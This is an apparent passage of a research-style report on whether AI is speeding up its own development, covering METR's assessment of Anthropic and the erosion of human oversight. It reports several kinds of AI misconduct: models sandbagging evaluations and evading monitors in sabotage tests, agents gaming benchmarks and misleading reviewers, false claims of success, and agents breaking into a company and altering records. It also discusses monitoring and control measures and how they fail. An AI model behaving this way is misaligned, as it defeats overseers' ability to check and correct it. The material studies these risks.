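For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early results and tested how well it predicted later ones, mainly those from the following six months, then repeated the process with one more result each time. This guards against choosing a steeply accelerating curve just because it fits past data well.

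Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training had not targeted. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

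So public data can reveal a large change of pace, but this change had a known technical cause. Reasoning models used more reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and more computing for each answer. The test does not show that AI did any of the research. Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. On any single measure, several accelerating curves matched the data well, so the test could not determine a precise growth rate.

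Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* examines the months in which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and then Mythos. He recalls that Epoch dated the faster trend to early 2024, just when commentators were saying that progress had hit a wall. In the worked example, a speed-up that large would show within about three months. People evidently take longer to recognise a speed-up when the data are sparse and they expect a slowdown.

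It was hard to tell whether Mythos was ahead of the trend. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index, but Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. One reader pointed out that both results used the same Anthropic scores, which outsiders had converted to Epoch's scale. METR's tests offered little help, because their longest task took 30 hours and Todd expected Mythos to have a time horizon of around 40 hours.

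Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up on an index where it had lagged.
- Anthropic had used far more computing than usual and couldn't repeat the increase. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times larger.
- AI was learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks accelerate.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

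He found the first two most plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that Anthropic's staff had become 1.6 times as productive, not four times as they had reported. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is the 20% speed-up from the worked example, which takes 16 months to show. If Todd was right, AI's contribution in early 2026 was too small for the public benchmarks to confirm or rule out.

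Other public data were just as hard to interpret. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. Either a feedback loop or a surge of customers for coding tools could explain both changes. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the 2026 update to METR's measurements, found horizons growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had taken up a sizable share of computing budgets.

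### Signs that might come earlier

Researchers have responded by proposing leading indicators, which appear before research speeds up, to go with lagging ones such as a measured speedup. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements, and the CSET workshop produced a similar list. Some of the main candidates are below.

| Indicator | Timing | How it can mislead |
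|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks, such as repeating a published experiment | Leading | Tests are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score |
| AI's ability to do messy tasks with unclear goals | Leading | Few good tests exist |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | Lagging | Larger training runs can produce the same gain |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Lagging | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
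| Number of human researchers | Lagging | It can stay high until automation is nearly complete |
| Gap between internal and public models | Lagging | Only the company can report it |

The earliest indicators are the least informative about actual research. A benchmark can show that AI is getting closer to automating the work without showing how far it still has to go. Data from inside companies is more informative, but it shows a change only after the change has begun. Headcount is the most misleading example, because AI can make researchers more valuable as long as some tasks still need people. A company might therefore hire more researchers right up to the point where it needs hardly any.

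Staff surveys are cheap and popular, but they can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at estimating their own gains from AI. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that waits for an AI able to replace its researchers could miss the speed-up from AI that helps them.

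The CSET authors suggest a partial solution to the timing problem. They arrange research work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy at the top. Data on the top rungs may not exist until shortly before full automation, but the time AI takes to climb from one lower rung to the next is some evidence of when it will reach the top. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs.

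Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend interpreting several measurements together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, while defects in AI-written work became more common, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also propose recording how researchers divide their time and listing the actions that AI may take without approval. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that they don't say what values should cause alarm.

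The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack. Analysts list the behaviours that would signal a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of them. The institute's seven indicators include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. They concern AI escaping control, and none of them measures the speed of research. The levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where control has failed at its foundations and corrective measures don't work. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

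These levels are hard to apply to real incidents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, which suggests level 1. They also attacked a real company and tried to alter the records, which suggests level 4, unless that level requires every item on its list. Two analysts who agree on everything the agents did could still report warnings three levels apart.

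## The speed-up measured at Anthropic in 2026

In the spring of 2026, public data was not enough to tell whether AI was speeding up its own development. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, work at the company and examine its private data. They wanted to know whether progress there had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress accelerating further. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

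### What the evaluators saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in different stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, headcounts, and records of which staff were responsible for which improvements. METR also saw internal surveys, counts of code written, and the company's spending on AI agents.

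Two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR believed they knew as much about measuring acceleration as anyone at the company. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

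Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Both exercised these rights. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

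People who fear acceleration have some reason to accept this defence, since publishing what sped up Anthropic might speed up its competitors too. But the redactions give readers only part of the case for the conclusion. Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case than it could print. METR is more cautious, writing that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

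### Twice the old pace

METR's main published measurement compares how fast Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew before and after October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

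The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores, but the estimate also depends on analysts' choices, such as where the old trend ends and which models to include. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Data from the spring show how much the measured speed-up can depend on the dividing date. Anthropic had calculated how fast its index was rising before and after various models, up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of the results. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger factor comes mostly from one jump over two months.

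Opus 4.7, the next public model, scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate. A reader cited these Anthropic figures in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* and argued that Mythos had probably not sped up research enough to improve Opus. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

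METR could also see the scores of the three unreleased models. Anthropic's published document for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Several high scores in a row are hard to explain as a single leap at Mythos.

Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, making the comparison misleading. The lower figure would also fit Todd's suggestion from the spring that Anthropic was catching up on an index where it had lagged. If so, part of the doubling was specific to Anthropic rather than shared by the frontier as a whole.

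All these figures describe "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can mark. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is concerned the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more multi-step tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Coding matters more than mathematics for a feedback loop in AI research, so Anthropic's index is a reasonable place to look for one, but it is less useful for judging how fast AI is improving at everything else.

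Some errors could instead make the measured speed-up too low. Anthropic's models are nearing the top score on many of its tests, which leaves less room for further progress to show. METR also cited signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that the index has at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

### How much of it came from AI

Laboratories can improve their models faster by spending more on computing, but METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the jump in scores. Anthropic was still using more computing each year, though that growth had not sped up in a way that would explain the jump. The remaining possible causes were AI's help, new research ideas, better data and changes in staffing.

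METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said the guess was substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express adds that AI's share grew over time.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old pace, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would progress at 1.2 times its old pace. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives the following results.

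| Current pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

This treats AI's help before October 2025 as negligible, so the true speed-up from AI is probably a little larger. The low end of METR's range equals Todd's estimate for early 2026, so a reader who trusts only that figure could believe that little had changed since the spring.

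Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If staff were 12 times as productive, something else would have to be slowing research severely for the company to be only twice as fast. The rise in their estimates may still be evidence of the direction of change.

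Ruling out computing as the cause does not by itself show that AI caused the speed-up, because other technical advances can also raise the pace. Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which researchers did not need AI to invent. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes much of that gain, but a later advance in training methods could have had a similar effect.

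Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. A company can speed up capabilities by shifting experiments there from safety, and METR had not reached a conclusion on whether Anthropic had done this.

Anthropic's staff said that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, and little from AI working entirely alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, but researchers described "signs of life", early results that made them expect such contributions soon.

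METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in the finding. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The finding also doesn't show that the process could sustain itself, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout.

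### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic had published its own assessment in August, in a 186-page risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position was that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

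METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

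Both descriptions are accurate if the number is 1.97, but readers would take rather different messages from them, and the public had only the more reassuring one. METR concluded that the published report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In the second document it published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Based on her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links capability thresholds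 to safeguards, she thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by the autumn.

Anthropic raised its public estimates during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September. It later gave a figure of 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. These estimates are lower than the one in the private August report, but they may not measure the same thing. In August Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. The 1.7 and METR's 1.9 compare the growth of test scores with the growth in an earlier period, whatever caused the difference.

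McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic's analysts can see the redacted evidence, but they aren't independent of the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving quickly, but a speed-up that alarms regulators could hurt it. METR found that the August report understated the acceleration, which suggests that Anthropic's wish to attract investors was not the main influence on what it published.

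### What forecasters had expected

Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate of staff productivity Todd used in the spring, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. METR's range starts at 1.3.

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of METR's text, explains that research ideas become harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. Evidence that changes the minds of people who expected the opposite deserves some extra weight. Even so, team members disagreed with one another after seeing the data, and only "most" of them accepted the estimate of about 2.

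The panel in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) considered a larger change, a tripling of the growth rate of effective computing power by 2029, and thought it unlikely. If each point on the capabilities index corresponds to a fixed percentage gain in effective computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed for algorithms, METR's central estimate is halfway to that tripling with more than two years left. But the comparison is loose, because Anthropic is one company and its index covers the tasks on which AI does best.

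Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting similar things. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But the trend so far covers the easier part of the work, and the remaining tasks may be the ones that AI finds hardest.

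In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, and asked where the intelligence explosion was. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which examined a different company and found that AI was helping people rather than doing research alone. AI's results on research tasks it does by itself could stay flat while researchers using it get faster. But flat results do count against the expectation that AI will soon contribute autonomously. Until someone examines OpenAI with similar access, it is hard to know whether Anthropic is typical.

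### Whether the sign came late

Critics of premise 2 can point out that people found the speed-up while they still directed the work. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, and METR judged that mid-July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A team of about two and a half people reached a usable estimate in eleven weeks. So AI research did not have to pass the point of no return before anyone could measure its acceleration.

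Advocates can reply that public confirmation came late. The acceleration began around October 2025, and the first public hint, the ambiguous score of Mythos Preview, came six months later. After ten months, Anthropic said publicly that research was significantly faster, and after about 13, outsiders confirmed a doubling. In the previous section's worked example, a doubling showed up after about three months, when the index was 4 points ahead of its old trend. Anthropic's index had been rising about 15 points a year, so a year at 1.9 times that pace would put it roughly 14 points ahead. The company was therefore about a year ahead of the old trend when the public got confirmation.

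METR attributes much of the change in late 2025 to other causes, so AI's own contribution probably started later and stayed hidden for somewhat less than the 13 months. Anthropic's private August report contained an estimate close to METR's, and a rule requiring the company to share it could have informed officials almost three months earlier. Such a rule would not have shortened the period in which Anthropic itself had only a few scores to go on.

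This evidence weakens premise 2 as a claim about what people can detect, but strengthens it as a claim about what the public will learn in time. Evaluators could detect the doubling only because a company invited them in and gave them data it was free to withhold. Even with the internal records, METR's staff disagreed over how much progress had sped up, and the share due to AI remained a guess.

The evidence also comes from an early and fairly mild stage, and the next change of pace might be harder or easier to detect. Continuous access would shorten the delay, since evaluators would not have to start from nothing. If confirming another doubling took 13 months again, the result would arrive in December 2027, around when Todd's extrapolation suggests Claude would be close to automating all of Anthropic's research.

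## How human oversight can weaken as AI does more of the research

Early warning helps only if people can still act on it. According to premise 3, automating AI research will weaken the oversight capacity they need to do so, meaning their ability to understand, check and halt what AI developers and their systems are doing. This decline involves several processes that can progress at different rates, though advocates often treat them as one. Researchers have measured some of these processes much better than others.

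### More code than people can read

The most detailed evidence comes from outside the AI laboratories. In June 2025 a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. It measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

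Because developers adopted AI tools at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's monthly output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to filter out company-wide trends. This design, a staggered difference-in-differences, isolates the effect of AI only if adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. At April 2026 levels of use, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.46-fold to AI. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their estimates of the average gain from adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

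The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

People still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before because the total had tripled, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

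The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same code than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they call the measures coarse. A merge rate is less informative if reviewers have become more lenient, and counts of reversals and quick fixes can miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

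A critic of premise 3 could conclude that the company had automated an expensive formality with no visible loss. But review also spreads knowledge of the code among staff, and the flat rates don't show whether that continued. The rates also wouldn't reflect the failures that matter most at an AI laboratory. If an AI system wrote a safety test that was too easy to pass, the code would run without errors and nobody would see a reason to reverse it.

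The company isn't an AI laboratory, and He and colleagues consider it an unusually favourable place for AI tools. The pressure may be greater at the laboratories. Anthropic's merged code per day rose eightfold, so each line would have received about an eighth of the human attention unless people spent more time reviewing.

### Approving work without following it

At the software company, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The records don't show whether reviewers read the code carefully before these silent approvals or approved it because the AI tool had found no problem. People probably rely more on AI checkers as their workload grows, but the study did not measure this reliance.

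It is hard to test whether oversight has weakened. Chan and colleagues propose that companies direct an AI system to subvert their research and see whether their oversight catches it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects that this mostly tests automated checkers, and that a company could pass even if its staff no longer understood the work. Chan and colleagues also suggest reviewing past defects to see how closely people had examined them, but this can help only after the defects are discovered.

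Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge the work. He and colleagues cite earlier research that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, which is already concentrated among experienced developers. Their own data do not measure skill. One of their results even suggests more contact with the work, since managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86% after adopting AI. But a manager can submit code she couldn't have written and can't properly assess. A laboratory could keep its researchers in practice by having them run some experiments unaided, though this would slow its work. The case for skill loss among AI researchers in particular is still mostly an argument by analogy.

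In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer explains how human approval can become a formality even if it is still required. He describes a judge deciding on bail who sees that an AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk" without a clear explanation, and he doubts that the judge will ever go against the label. That system is simple, and the judge knows the setting well. Someone asked to approve a new AI system would have to weigh arguments from a highly capable AI about an even more capable one, and would find it much harder to refuse.

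Under the narrow demand for human direction, a signature that depended entirely on the AI's account of its own work would still count.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of the monitoring inside AI companies relies on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out. Developers did not originally design it for monitoring, but people or other AI systems can read it for signs that a model is pursuing something it shouldn't. Gizmodo reported that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this a valuable but "fragile" way of watching AI agents.

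OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its technical document reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its chain of thought compared with previous models, according to The Stack. OpenAI also tests how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and a higher score is worse for monitoring. Forkast reports that the score rose from 16.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 60.9% for Astra.

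OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage exercises. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, so the company thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

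The same document also reports reassuring findings. OpenAI judges Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend, and better at staying within what users have authorised. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. As the reasoning became harder to read, OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes considerable computing power.

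However, fewer flags may not mean that a model is behaving better. If the monitors rely partly on its written reasoning, they will also flag it less when it reveals less there. Tests that check what the model did are less affected by this problem.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

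Astra is one model from one company. Anthropic wrote in August that misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.8 still tended to show in its reasoning, but warned that this might not be true of future models. However, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the problem, and its tests are the most direct measurement of any erosion of oversight inside an AI laboratory.

### What outsiders see, and what a halt would cost

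The Beijing scientists who called for human approval of self-improvement in 2024 did not say what would make that approval meaningful. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tried to answer that question after a two-day workshop with 20 people from industry, academia, civil society and government. It describes two groups of risks. As companies hand research to AI agents, people may stop noticing accidents, misuse, or agents that undermine safety work or use the company's computers for their own purposes. And if research speeds up greatly, safety measures and government action may fall behind, a problem the paper calls adaptation lag.

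They define two thresholds and attach two safeguards to each. A company crosses Threshold One when doing without AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe.
2. Developers should have reliable tools to detect AI agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting training runs without permission.

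AI agents cross Threshold Two when they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues accept that this may never happen. Before it does:

3. Developers should promptly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
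4. Developers should secure their most important software against theft, including theft by their own AI systems.

The third safeguard addresses a gap that existed when it was proposed. The American and British government institutes tested models before public release but had no way to assess models that companies used only internally. Governments could therefore be a model behind the companies, as the public is, unless a company invited evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR.

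A company that has passed Threshold One would lose more by switching off its AI agents than by dismissing half its researchers. At the software company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the study and reviewed 84%, so a halt would have removed most of the writing and much of the checking at once. As a company relies more on AI, a manager who suspects a problem with an AI system therefore has more reason to hope she is wrong. Competition would add to the pressure to keep going, since rivals would keep working.

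This is an argument about incentives, and the workshop did not test it. Its weak point is that a laboratory could go back to the previous model and lose some months of progress, rather than give up agents entirely, as long as the problem didn't affect that model too.

Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as nonbinding communication tools, not triggers for action. They want developers to maintain their understanding as automation proceeds, and they don't propose stopping it. Someone can therefore accept premise 3 and still prefer stronger safeguards to a ban. That choice depends on whether developers can meet the first safeguard, which requires them to "fully understand" processes that grow larger and faster every year.

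### Conditions for going ahead

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The organisers wanted a list of concrete, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. One member couldn't imagine a reasonable list and withdrew. The others, all sceptical about RSI, spent two sessions filling a spreadsheet with conditions.

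The conditions had little in common. Some were practical, such as first reducing the weaknesses that an AI system could exploit in computer networks. Others required a deep understanding of how to make more advanced AI serve humanity. One, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the resulting AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Conitzer offers two explanations. Members had different processes in mind, some with people approving each step and others with people supplying only hardware. They also imagined different outcomes. The process might produce a much stronger version of current AI that still works mainly through computers, AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, or AI whose concepts people cannot grasp. In the third case, he suggests, asking for human feedback might be like asking a dog whether the family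 should move to Japan or Turkey. Better network security would help with the first outcome but do almost nothing about the third.

The group was already worried about RSI, so it was not a representative sample of experts, and it had only two sessions. Even so, its difficulty matters for proposals such as Brakel's to limit RSI until researchers know how to make it safe, because someone would have to define what counts as knowing. Companies that plan to continue face the same problem, because they need conditions too. Conitzer's first condition is clearer thinking about which outcomes to expect.

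### When AI does the overseeing

AI can also do oversight work that people have no time for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the score before trying again.

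The agents improved the models on all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods from six experienced researchers. Starting the agents from ideas submitted by 28 researchers across the study did not improve the results.

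The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and present the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

A further experiment came closer to AI overseeing its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten known problems.

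The study's agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and an Opus 4.8 monitor had to approve the code. A later scan found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. The agents and monitors were the same model, so they may share blind spots, and nobody can count cheating that the monitors missed.

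Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had published the main objection three months earlier, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Their argument doesn't assume that AI agents try to sabotage anything. Before deploying a new system, someone has to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. This requires judgements on which people are systematically unreliable, such as how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't catch. Their errors may also look unfamiliar to reviewers, and their arguments may eventually become too hard to follow. Reviewers with more to read will be more inclined to approve work without checking it carefully.

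Combining the evidence is also a problem, because ten studies by copies of one agent may all depend on the same assumption. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each study. If the studies are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in a thousand. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that a dangerous model passes every study when it is. The chance of ten passes then rises to about one in ten, even though each study followed its method correctly.

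Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, but they can point to early signs of the errors they fear. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues cite the earlier paper but place their own task outside its warning, because benchmarks rather than open-ended human judgement determined whether a method worked. Someone still has to decide whether ten benchmarked problems cover what could go wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. They also expect slower progress on problems that appear only over days of work than on capability, where feedback is easier to get. Conitzer more bluntly calls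 leaving all alignment research to AI close to a contradiction in terms, because building the final AI researcher would itself be the last alignment work people did.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If people with AI assistance kept finding the errors as the agents improved, this would count strongly against premise 3.

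### Gradual or sudden

The evidence shows that human review became less thorough at one software company and that one leading model's reasoning became harder to monitor. Similar pressure on review probably exists at AI laboratories, whose output is growing fast. Skill loss among AI researchers and the rising cost of a halt remain plausible conjectures. Nobody has shown that oversight as a whole has declined, because developers have also added monitoring and AI can check more work than people could. Chan and colleagues treat whether oversight can keep pace as an empirical question that cannot be answered with existing data.

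Clymer and colleagues thought growing automation was "unlikely to catch developers off guard", since companies can track how much work their agents do. That was true of the software company, whose review practices changed over months in a way that anyone with access to the records could have seen. But a company could lose much of its ability to read its models' reasoning with a single upgrade, because OpenAI's measure of a model's control over its reasoning nearly quadrupled from one model to the next.

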